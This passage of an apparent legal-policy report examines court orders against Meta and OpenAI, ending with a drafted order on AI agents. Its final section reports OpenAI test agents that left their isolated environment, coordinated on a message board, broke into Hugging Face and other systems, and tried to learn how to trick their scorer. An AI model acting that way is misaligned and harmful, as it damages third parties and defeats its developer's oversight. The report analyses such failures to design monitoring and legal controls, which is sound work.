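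The comparison to factory pollution would fit an AI chatbot less well. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the harmful text is the product itself, not a byproduct like smoke. The developer would find it harder than Meta to claim that someone else wrote the text, but it could argue that an order about the chatbot's answers regulates speech.

### How the judge handled the experts

The experts disagreed about the scientific evidence. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Jean Twenge, also for the state, testified that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression. She added that people in experiments who quit or cut back become less lonely and less depressed.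 Three experts for Meta replied that the studies do not definitively establish a causal link.

Biedscheid sided with the state. He thought Meta's experts had analyzed the evidence too restrictively and that it was better to consider it as a whole. He also noted that none of the three experts regularly treated patients. That is a weak reason to discount their analysis, because experience with individual patients does not settle a question about a whole population.

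Ward's estimate deserves some caution because a one-time survey cannot easily distinguish teenagers who became depressed because they used social media from those who used it more because they were depressed. Ward adjusted for other factors the survey recorded and drew on the wider medical literature, but he could not adjust for factors the survey left out.

The order depends only partly on that number. Under New Mexico law, a company's conduct is a cause of harm if it contributes to the result and is a significant link to it, even if there are other causes. To order a remedy, the judge must find that harm is ongoing or highly probable. Biedscheid wrote that even without Ward's percentages, features that quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. He could therefore act on evidence that a cautious scientist would call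 incomplete.

Other companies' platforms also contributed to the harm. Surveys in the trial record found that 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The state's own representative testified that criminals used Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion, in which someone threatens to expose a victim's intimate images. Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the responsibility but held that this did not excuse Meta. That is a sensible rule for deciding liability, but it complicates the remedy. Ward's estimates concerned social media in general, so nobody can use them to predict how much New Mexico's teenagers would benefit if Meta complied perfectly.

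### What Meta has to do in New Mexico

The New Mexico order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricts AI chatbots and requires warnings, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Judge Biedscheid wrote that he had to address the nuisance without making Meta's platforms uncompetitive or unworkable, which is similar to weighing the hardships on each side under the *eBay* test.

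KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026) reported that the state had asked for the 90-hour limit before the second phase began. The limit averages three hours a day, and a teenager could use fewer hours during the week and more at the weekend. It would still affect the heaviest users. An expert calculated from Meta's data that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours in a thirty-day month. Obeying the 90-hour limit would cut their use by more than a third. The two-hour limit in the consent judgment, about 60 hours a month, would cut it by more than half.

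The warnings respond to a finding that Meta did not adequately disclose the risks. Meta publishes reports on how common rule-breaking is on its platforms, but neither its website's home page nor the account sign-up process links directly to the section that contains them.

The chatbot restrictions are the part of the two orders most relevant to frontier AI. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified that adults and adolescents could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualized exchanges. A reviewer can use test accounts to check whether a company is obeying an order to keep minors off a chatbot, subject to the same mistakes about age. If minors can still use the chatbot but it must avoid certain subjects, the reviewer has to try many conversations and can never be sure of having tried the right ones.

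Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. He and the parties found no earlier New Mexico case that had created such a fund, so he relied on decisions from elsewhere, including a California case about lead paint. An expert for the state had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid considered that too long for a remedy limited to present harm and present risk, and the programme will last five years, according to Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*. Attorney General Raúl Torrez told the newspaper that the state's executive and legislature will help decide how to spend the money.

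| | Multistate consent judgment | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Settlement during a trial | Judge's decision after a trial |
| Time limit | Two hours a day by default | 90 hours a month |
| Other product terms | Night block, no notifications in school hours, hidden like counts, age checks | Include chatbot restrictions and warnings |
| Deadline for product changes | Six months | None |
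| Payment | About $12.7 billion over ten years, and $5.3 billion more if rivals join | $567 million fund, besides $375 million in penalties |
| Meta's position | Consented | Said it would appeal |

It is less clear who will check Meta's compliance in New Mexico. The state asked for an independent monitor, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm* (2026). Without one, the attorney general would have to find violations himself and prove them to the judge. He could check the time limit and the warnings with test accounts, but he would struggle to find out how many teenagers Meta had classified as adults.

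Because the order protects only children in New Mexico, Meta has to work out where its users are as well as how old they are. The multistate judgment largely avoids the location problem. Many people cross every day between Sunland Park, New Mexico, and neighboring El Paso, Texas. If a teenager lives in one city and goes to school in the other, Meta has to know whether hours spent in Texas count toward the 90. A teenager can also use a virtual private network, which makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. Meta could avoid these problems by applying the limit to the whole country, but one state's judge cannot easily require that.

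Meta said it would appeal. Obvious targets include the application of nuisance law to social media, the treatment of Section 230, and the fund, which has no New Mexico precedent. The judge's power to order technical changes may be easier to defend. Biedscheid cited at length a 1974 case in which the state's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the city of Hobbs to install new water lines, improve the quality of its treated sewage and connect affected customers for free, all by a deadline.

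### Should a judge design an app?

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, objects that judges are not product designers. A judge who sets a 90-hour limit is making a choice that a company would normally make after testing several versions on its users. The judge sees the product during one trial, hears about alternatives mainly from the two sides' experts, and cannot quickly try something else if the first choice works badly. Teenagers might respond to a monthly limit by moving to an app with fewer protections, and a court could not reliably predict from trial evidence how many would.

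Part of this objection applies to any limit. Two hours a day is as arbitrary as 90 hours a month, and a legislature would also have to pick a number. Courts also routinely judge product designs when someone claims that a car or a machine is defective. But in those cases the judge or jury usually decides only whether the existing design was acceptable, and the manufacturer then works out how to replace it, whereas Biedscheid had to choose the replacement.

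Negotiation reduces the problem considerably. Meta's technical experts took part in more than two years of talks, so the company could reject terms its engineers could not carry out. That may be why the consent judgment has detailed error ceilings and a deadline for product changes. A judge could hardly have set different ceilings for each age band and method after a three-week trial, and if he had, Meta would have challenged every one on appeal.

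The disadvantage is that Meta could also reject terms that would have cost it too much. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, criticizes the settlement for not changing the recommendation engine, the software that predicts which posts and accounts will hold a user's attention and shows them. According to testimony in New Mexico, Meta uses it to maximize engagement for teenagers as well as adults. The criticism is a strong one, because the engine operates throughout the two hours that the settlement allows.

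The recommendation engine was also central to the evidence on sexual exploitation. In June 2019 Meta's staff found that teenagers held 26% of the accounts the engine recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who try to win children's trust in order to abuse them. An employee wrote in 2020 that a feature suggesting people a user might know was responsible for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules.

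It is reasonable to leave the recommendation engine out of an order, because a vague instruction to recommend healthier content would be too imprecise to enforce and a precise one might amount to regulating speech. But Meta measured in 2019 how often it recommended teenagers to suspected abusers. A court might avoid both problems by ordering the company to bring that rate below a stated level and having an auditor repeat the measurement. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms who testified for New Mexico, explained that the same software could be trained to give more weight to safety and wellbeing.

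Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified in the New Mexico trial, criticizes the settlement for letting Meta decide what counts as harm. A company with that power can improve its figures by narrowing the definition. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert who testified on possible remedies, found the same fault in Meta's public reports on rule-breaking. He explained that they measure the problems Meta can detect rather than how often teenagers encounter suicide content or sexual approaches.

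An auditor needs fixed definitions, and the states accepted these, but the auditor could still check them against evidence outside Meta's control. It could regularly ask a random sample of teenagers what had happened to them on Instagram in the past week and compare their answers with Meta's records. If many teenagers described unwanted sexual messages and the records showed few, the definition would be the likely cause of the difference.

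Torrez considers his state's order stronger than the settlement, Fortune reported. He has a good case on money. New Mexico won $942 million in total. If some fifty states and territories divided the settlement's $12.7 billion equally, each would get about $250 million over ten years, and most of them have more people than New Mexico. The chatbot restrictions and warnings also support his view. But the settlement is stricter on time limits and has a deadline, while Meta can keep fighting the New Mexico order in the appeals courts. Torrez also complained, KANW reported, that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online.

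Over the next year or two, the settlement will probably change more for teenagers than New Mexico's order will. The order may still have contributed to the settlement. Biedscheid ruled less than three weeks before Meta settled with the other states, and Meta already knew from the New Mexico jury's verdict how much a trial could cost. There is no direct evidence that the ruling or the verdict affected the negotiations, which had been going on for years.

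### What the numbers can and cannot measure

The two main performance terms in the consent judgment measure how accurately Meta recognizes teenagers and how quickly it answers their reports. Neither measures whether teenagers sleep better, or whether fewer of them harm themselves or fall victim to sextortion.

Such a target would be difficult to write fairly because, as Biedscheid acknowledged, rates of depression depend on families, schools, poverty and other apps. In New Mexico, major depressive episodes among young people had been rising fairly steadily since 2009, with a sharper increase around the Covid-19 pandemic. If a court had fined Meta whenever the rate rose, it would sometimes have punished the company for things Meta did not control, and a fall in the rate would have given the company credit it might not deserve.

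The settlement also sets up a research foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific American. The foundation's work could help close the gap, particularly if Meta introduced the time limits on different dates in different places. Researchers could then compare teenagers who already had the limits with similar teenagers who did not.

An AI developer under a court order would probably face similarly limited targets. An auditor can measure how often a filter misses dangerous requests in a test set, and how quickly the company closes the account of someone planning an attack. But serious attacks are too rare for a yearly count to show whether the safeguards have made them less likely.

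## OpenAI in court: from blocking one account to approving new models

Plaintiffs have also asked courts for orders against AI developers, and the requests involving OpenAI vary widely in scope. A woman in San Francisco wanted the company to keep one man off ChatGPT. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide wanted changes to how ChatGPT responds to talk of self-harm. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without outside approval. The narrower requests are much easier to turn into an enforceable order, but they do less about the dangers of frontier models.

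### Keeping one man off ChatGPT

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California court for an emergency order against OpenAI. According to her lawyers' filing, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT heavily for months and become convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. The application alleges that ChatGPT told him he was a "level 10 in sanity" and produced dozens of false psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. It also alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat.

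According to the application, OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop him. In August 2025 its safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and closed it. The company rejected his appeal, then reversed that decision the next day and apologized to him. In November Doe reported him as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

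Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating a bomb threat. The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail. Doe sued OpenAI the next day and asked the court to make the company:

- keep him off his account and all its other products;
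- make sure he had not opened new accounts;
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT;
- warn the police and anyone else he might be targeting, if it had reason to believe he was a threat;
- preserve his chat logs and give her a complete copy.

On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He also ordered the company to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17.

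Before trial, a California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. This helped Doe because she said her life was in danger, while OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, so leaving it suspended would do the company almost no harm. The order still mattered because OpenAI had closed this account before and then reversed the decision. If it did so again while the order was in force, it would risk contempt.

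An order like this avoids most of the difficulties of supervising an AI system. An account is either open or closed, so nobody needs an agreed measure of safety, and OpenAI can replace its models without affecting the order. But the order leaves ChatGPT unchanged, so another user with similar delusions would get the same answers. This man could also turn to a rival's chatbot, which the order does not cover.

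Doe's request for warnings would have been harder to enforce. OpenAI would have had to decide whether it had "any reason to believe" that he threatened someone. The company had applied a similar test to him in August 2025, when its software flagged him as dangerous and a safety employee then decided that the suspension was a mistake. A judge would struggle to punish OpenAI for a wrong decision unless the order explained what counts as a threat.

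### The user nobody heard

The order also restricted someone who was not a party to the case. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh objected that Doe's lawyers had discussed the burden on OpenAI but not on the man himself. People use ChatGPT to write, so cutting someone off limits what he can easily say. OpenAI may choose to do that, but when a court orders it, the government is restricting speech and the First Amendment applies. Volokh cited Supreme Court cases about officials who pressed private companies to suppress other people's speech.

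He accepted that the state can restrict the speech of someone it has jailed or committed. But he doubted that a court could do so through an emergency order in a separate lawsuit, without hearing from that person.

Volokh's procedural point is the stronger of the two. The Constitution does not protect threats, and a suspension of a few weeks is a modest restriction if the danger is real. But the suspension also blocks harmless uses, such as drafting a job application, so the man should have a chance to respond before a court extends it. The judge can notify him and, if he is still too ill to take part, appoint someone to speak for him. A court can later restore his account, but it cannot undo the disclosure of his private chat logs to his opponent's lawyers.

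### Changing how ChatGPT responds to suicide

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* asks for damages and for an order that would change the product itself. OpenAI would have to:

- verify users' ages and give parents control over their children's accounts;
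- end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of self-harm or suicide;
- refuse to give such methods, in a way that users cannot get around;
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warn users about the risk of psychological dependence;
- submit to quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor.

Parental controls and warnings are design terms, which an auditor can check by opening an account. OpenAI could also use a filter to end conversations, and an auditor could test the filter separately. It is less certain that the filter would help, because someone in crisis may react badly if the conversation ends suddenly. The court would therefore need to hear from clinicians about what ChatGPT should display instead.

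The demand for refusals that nobody can bypass is the weakest term. Refusing is largely learned behaviour, and no developer can promise that it will never fail. OpenAI would probably be in breach from the first day, and a judge would have to decide which failures were serious enough to punish. A limit on how often ChatGPT may fail a stated test would be more useful. The test would need to include long conversations, because a model may refuse at first and comply hours later.

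Quarterly audits can also be too infrequent to examine each new model before the next one is released. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI notes that the company released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. An auditor who came in February and May would have missed GPT-5.4 while it was the newest model. It would be safer to require an audit whenever OpenAI releases a model, as well as at fixed intervals.

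### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people and wounding six others in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

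The lawsuit covers much more than the shooting. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance, the claim that succeeded against Meta in New Mexico. He alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and collected children's data.

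In June Florida asked for relatively little redesign. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state wanted civil penalties and an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, among other changes. The state also wants the court to find that distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The penalties could reach $10,000 for each willful violation, twice the maximum in New Mexico.

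The two sides first fought over which court should hear the case. A defendant can move a lawsuit from state to federal court if the suit depends on federal law, and OpenAI did so on July 2, citing a claim that drew on COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. OpenAI argued that applying COPPA to AI was a new federal question and that only federal courts could hear a state's attempt to enforce the law. Uthmeier replied that he had sued only under Florida law, that his complaint expressly disclaimed any federal claim, and that OpenAI wanted to delay the case.

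*OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported the case's move to federal court. By mid-September it was on its way back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No judge had yet considered whether ChatGPT was dangerous, although the move to federal court and back had taken about ten weeks, longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

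### The six terms of the September motion

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would last until the trial ends. The table lists its six terms, combining accounts from WLRN and WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

| What OpenAI would have to do | How someone could check it | Main difficulty |
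|---|---|---|
| Develop no new AI models without independent safeguards and approval | Ask whether approval came first | Who approves, and by what standard |
| Stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Test accounts, and a sample of users whose ages are known | Identifying users' ages and locations |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without notice to parents, their consent and age checks | Inspect the sign-up process and stored data | Finding children who claim to be older |
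| Stop calling ChatGPT safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users at every login | Read the advertisements and log in | The parties dispute whether these claims are false |
| Stop ChatGPT from claiming human feelings or thought, and from using first-person language | Test conversations | This is learned behaviour, and the word "I" is often harmless |
| Stop prolonging conversations to hold users' attention | Test conversations | Telling a hook from a useful follow-up question |

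Uthmeier also argues for an easier test than most plaintiffs face. According to WPTV, he says he has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, because Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices expressly allows the state to seek injunctions. On that reading, he would not have to prove irreparable harm or show that money would be an inadequate remedy, both of which *eBay* requires of plaintiffs in federal court.

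Even if the judge agrees, Uthmeier still has to connect each term to a law that OpenAI has probably broken. OpenAI could object that a temporary order should not go further than the lawsuit. Uthmeier can answer that his complaint asks the court to end a public nuisance, which is a broad request. But a judge might reasonably wonder why the most drastic term appeared only in September.

The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* covered the motion. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times in late October still described it as a request.

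### Evidence that fits some terms better than others

The evidence on advertising fits the state's claims best. Altman promoted one version of ChatGPT as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and OpenAI ran a campaign in which a family used ChatGPT to help manage a 2,000-acre farm. The complaint contrasts this with a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of answers about news events. That figure does not measure how often ChatGPT is wrong about crops. But Uthmeier also alleges that the advertisements never mentioned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and a law against deceptive marketing covers that kind of omission.

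The evidence on children is more mixed. Uthmeier cites research which found that teenagers who spend more time on ChatGPT are lonelier, but lonely teenagers may also turn to chatbots for company. He has better evidence that OpenAI does little to keep young children out. He alleges that the free version does not verify age and that the paid version asks for an age it cannot check, WPTV reported. But OpenAI has software that predicts which accounts belong to minors and applies stricter safeguards to them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. The judge would need to find out how often that software is wrong, as an auditor must now do for Meta.

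Uthmeier bases his case for the bar on new models mainly on incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, including those of the company Hugging Face in July. He also says that agents disrupted RubyGems, a service for software developers, and tried to get into computers at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

These incidents are serious, and much better evidence of danger than a survey of teenagers. But they all became public after Uthmeier filed his complaint, and most have little to do with advertising or with Floridians who use ChatGPT. Consumer-protection law normally governs what a company does in trade, so it wouldn't usually cover an agent that escapes during training, before anyone can buy it. One incident fits better, because agents published 53 images that belonged to ChatGPT users. A court could call exposing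 customers' data in this way an unfair practice, but that would more naturally lead to an order about protecting the data than one about all new models.

In another incident, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to an Australian government website that held private healthcare information. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a routine inbox. None of the six terms on Uthmeier's list would make OpenAI report a breach sooner. A duty to report within, say, three days would take little effort to meet and be easy to check, and the people affected could use the warning to protect themselves.

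### Using executives' own warnings

Uthmeier relies heavily on statements by people at OpenAI. Five days before Uthmeier filed the motion, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that it will stay under human control. Paul Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's board, had written that the company was not "currently on track" to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

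Uthmeier presents these warnings as consent. In the motion, he wrote that this was "a rare request" because the defendants had publicly endorsed it, and that they had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*). In a video, he invited Altman to join the request.

This overstates what they said. Altman has called for countries to work together on AI safety. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still oppose one that binds only itself, since its competitors would continue and might be no more careful. OpenAI took this position in its reply, saying it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a limited legal defence because courts decide cases about the defendant before them. New Mexico's judge held that harm caused by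 other platforms did not excuse Meta.

The warnings are more useful as evidence. OpenAI's lawyers will find it hard to call the risk imaginary when Christiano, a member of the company's own board, has described it in public. His statements also support the term on advertising. If OpenAI tells customers that its products are safe while one of its directors writes that its efforts to control them are inadequate, a judge could conclude that customers are being misled. But Christiano was writing about future loss of control, and an advertisement for a farming assistant makes a different claim about safety.

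### Who would approve a new model?

A workable order would have to name the third-party reviewer or explain how to choose one. The terms reported in the press do neither. They also leave out the standard for approval, the evidence the reviewer may see, the deadline for a decision and any way to appeal. Without a deadline, a reviewer could block a model indefinitely by never deciding.

Even the basic meaning is uncertain. WLRN described a bar on new models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), gave the phrase as "third-party approved safety guardrails". The first wording might require an outsider to build the safeguards and approve the model, while the second could let OpenAI build the safeguards itself and have an outsider approve only those. OpenAI could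 not safely guess which one the court meant.

The word "developing" also creates problems. OpenAI trains many small models for experiments, including some to study safety, and retrains existing models to correct faults. If a retrained model counts as new, the order could delay those corrections while the older versions stay on the market, including the chatbot that Uthmeier describes as dangerous to children.

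Courts in earlier cases gave reviewers less power or clearer instructions. Guidehouse checked Meta's advertising figures against targets both sides had accepted. Microsoft's technical committee could report violations but not block a product. The FDA can keep Philips from selling breathing machines, but it is a public agency with published rules, and Philips agreed to its role. A private reviewer who could stop OpenAI's development would have more authority than the special master whose appointment the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1998. That decision does not bind a Florida court, but OpenAI would cite it.

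Altman's phrase about an extremely strong case could supply part of the missing standard. Engineers in other fields use a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A judge could order OpenAI to write one for each new model above a stated size, give it to a named reviewer who would publish any objections, and answer those objections. This would leave open how strong the argument has to be, but the judge could enforce these duties without deciding that first.

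### A pause that OpenAI had already announced

On September 25, three days before the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company repeated this when reporters asked about Florida's request.

OpenAI can argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary, while Florida can respond that the company would lose little by being required to do what it is already doing. Doe's case raised the same issue on a much smaller scale. OpenAI had suspended the account before Judge Kahn ruled, and he made the suspension binding.

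A similar order would suit Florida better than the one it requested. The court could require OpenAI to maintain the pause until it had described the new safeguards in writing and an agreed expert had tested them. The order would cover an identifiable group of models and build on a commitment the company had made itself. It would stop OpenAI from deciding alone that its safeguards were good enough. The judge would still need the expert's help to decide whether the tests were adequate, but would not have to supervise every model OpenAI builds.

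If a company expects a state to turn each voluntary safety promise it announces into a court order, its lawyers may advise it to announce less. A judge could reduce this effect by setting an early end date for the order and letting OpenAI return to court as soon as it had evidence that the safeguards worked.

### How far a Florida order can reach

OpenAI could apply most of the six terms only in Florida. It could block minors in the state or show a warning to users who log in there, though it would sometimes get users' locations wrong. It could also give ChatGPT different instructions for conversations with Floridians, without training a separate model.

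OpenAI is based in San Francisco and offers the same models across the country, so a Florida judge who stopped it from training a model would affect every state. In the complaint, Uthmeier had asked the court to end unlawful practices "in the State of Florida", but the term on new models, as reported, has no similar limit.

A court with authority over a company can sometimes order it to act in another state. The harder question is whether Florida's law can govern work done in California for customers everywhere. States have some power to pass laws that affect businesses elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. But California had set a condition for selling pork within its borders, rather than ordering farmers in Iowa to rebuild their barns.

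Florida could follow that example by asking the court to bar OpenAI from offering a model in Florida until an independent reviewer had approved it. OpenAI could then get approval or leave the state's market, where it has millions of users. This version would be easier to defend, but it would protect people less, because an agent that escapes from a training computer in California can attack a website in Florida whether or not OpenAI sells anything there.

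Altman lives in California, and in the federal court filings his lawyers reserved the right to raise a separate defence, that Florida courts have no authority over him personally. If he succeeds, an order against the company could still bind him as an officer, but the state could not make him pay damages or penalties in this case.

Lawsuits from more states may complicate court-ordered approval of new models. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October under its own consumer-protection law and also wants an injunction. If Texas and Florida each won an approval requirement and chose different reviewers, one might approve a model that the other rejected. OpenAI would in practice have to satisfy the stricter reviewer. The states that settled with Meta avoided this problem by negotiating one set of terms and forming a joint committee. Only Florida and New Mexico rejected that settlement, according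 to the Hindustan Times, so Florida may prefer its own order even if other states offer to cooperate.

### Objections based on free speech

Several of the terms would control what ChatGPT can say, most clearly the ban on first-person language. Uthmeier wants to stop users from believing they are talking to a being with feelings, which is a reasonable aim for children and for people who are confused about what is real. But OpenAI could comply by changing "I'm so glad you told me" to "ChatGPT is so glad you told it", which would hardly reduce the emotional pull. Read strictly, the ban might also stop ChatGPT from writing a user's cover letter in the first person.

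An order barring ChatGPT from claiming to have feelings or consciousness would address the harm more directly. A reviewer could ask ChatGPT thousands of questions about its inner life and count the answers that violate the order. The order would also be easier to justify under the First Amendment, because a company has no right to mislead customers about what it is selling. It would need an exception for fiction, such as when a novelist asks for a story about a lonely robot.

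Whether a court could order the warning at login depends on its wording. WLRN reported that the state wants to make OpenAI warn that ChatGPT is "unsafe, unreliable, and inaccurate". ChatGPT does make mistakes, and courts often let governments require companies to disclose plain facts like that. But whether it is unsafe is the main issue for trial. An order to call ChatGPT unsafe at every login would force OpenAI to concede the case before a jury had heard it.

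OpenAI's arguments in other lawsuits suggest how it may defend this one. Families of people killed in the university shooting, and some survivors, have sued the company in federal court. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that it cannot be liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

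If Florida's courts agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the state would lose its defective design claims, which are the most natural basis for an order to redesign it. The deceptive advertising claim would survive, because a company can mislead customers about a service as well as a product. Florida might then win an order that changed what OpenAI says about ChatGPT without changing ChatGPT itself.

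### Objections based on federal policy

The Trump administration opposes strict state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order stating that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told officials to work with Congress on a light national standard to replace differing state rules.

An executive order cannot by itself override a state's consumer-protection law. Congress can override one, and a federal statute on frontier models might block some or all of what Florida is asking for. Until then, OpenAI can cite the president's policy when the judge considers the public interest, but the policy is not a complete defence.

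COPPA is a more immediate problem for the state because it is already law. The federal judge's decision to return the case to state court left open whether Florida can use its own law to impose duties that differ from the federal rules on children's data. That dispute affects only one of the six terms. The bar on new models faces a different federal objection, that a single county court would be setting national policy on a technology the federal government treats as a matter of competition with China.

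## AI agents that attacked real systems: drafting an order and testing it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Florida cites the attack in asking a court to halt OpenAI's work on new models. A court could instead issue a much narrower order aimed at this failure. The published investigations contain enough detail to draft such an order and find where it would not work.

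### What happened in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each had to break into a piece of software inside a closed environment and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead exchanged messages on an improvised message board and got onto the internet, where they began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

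Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from the safety group Redwood Research, wrote that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

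Tasks that may have had no solution made the problem worse, because the agents tried riskier methods instead of giving up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI also had several warnings that it missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, but OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and staff linked it to the breach a day later.

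OpenAI then made a number of changes, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later posts:

- It locked away the research model's parameters and stopped research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then restarted them one type at a time under tighter controls.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding successful work, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
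- It separated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems.
- It required automated monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time.
- For the most serious alerts, it told staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.
- It expanded training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible, and began building training that teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

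OpenAI chose these measures itself and could relax any of them. A court order would mainly add an outside check and a penalty if OpenAI relaxed them.

### An illustrative order

The draft order below is an illustration written for this report, and no party has proposed it. It assumes that a plaintiff has proved a claim that would support such an order, or that the developer has agreed to one.

1. Systems covered. This order applies to every AI model that the developer trains, tests or uses, whether or not it releases the model, if the model can run code or control other software.
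2. Forbidden outcome. A covered model must not enter, or try to enter, a computer system without permission from a person entitled to give it. A message from another AI agent or an automatic reply is not permission.
3. Test and threshold. Before the developer trains a covered model with tools, lets staff use it or releases it, the reviewer must run it 3,000 times on tasks that the developer has not seen. The model passes if it never breaks clause 2.
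4. Reviewer's access. The reviewer may run any covered model with and without its safeguards, and may read complete and unaltered records of its activity.
5. New models. A model needs a new test after any further training and before it receives a new kind of tool.
6. Power to stop a run. If monitoring detects a likely breach of clause 2, the developer must stop the run within 30 minutes unless staff have established that the alarm is false. The reviewer may order a stop of up to 72 hours, which only the judge may extend.
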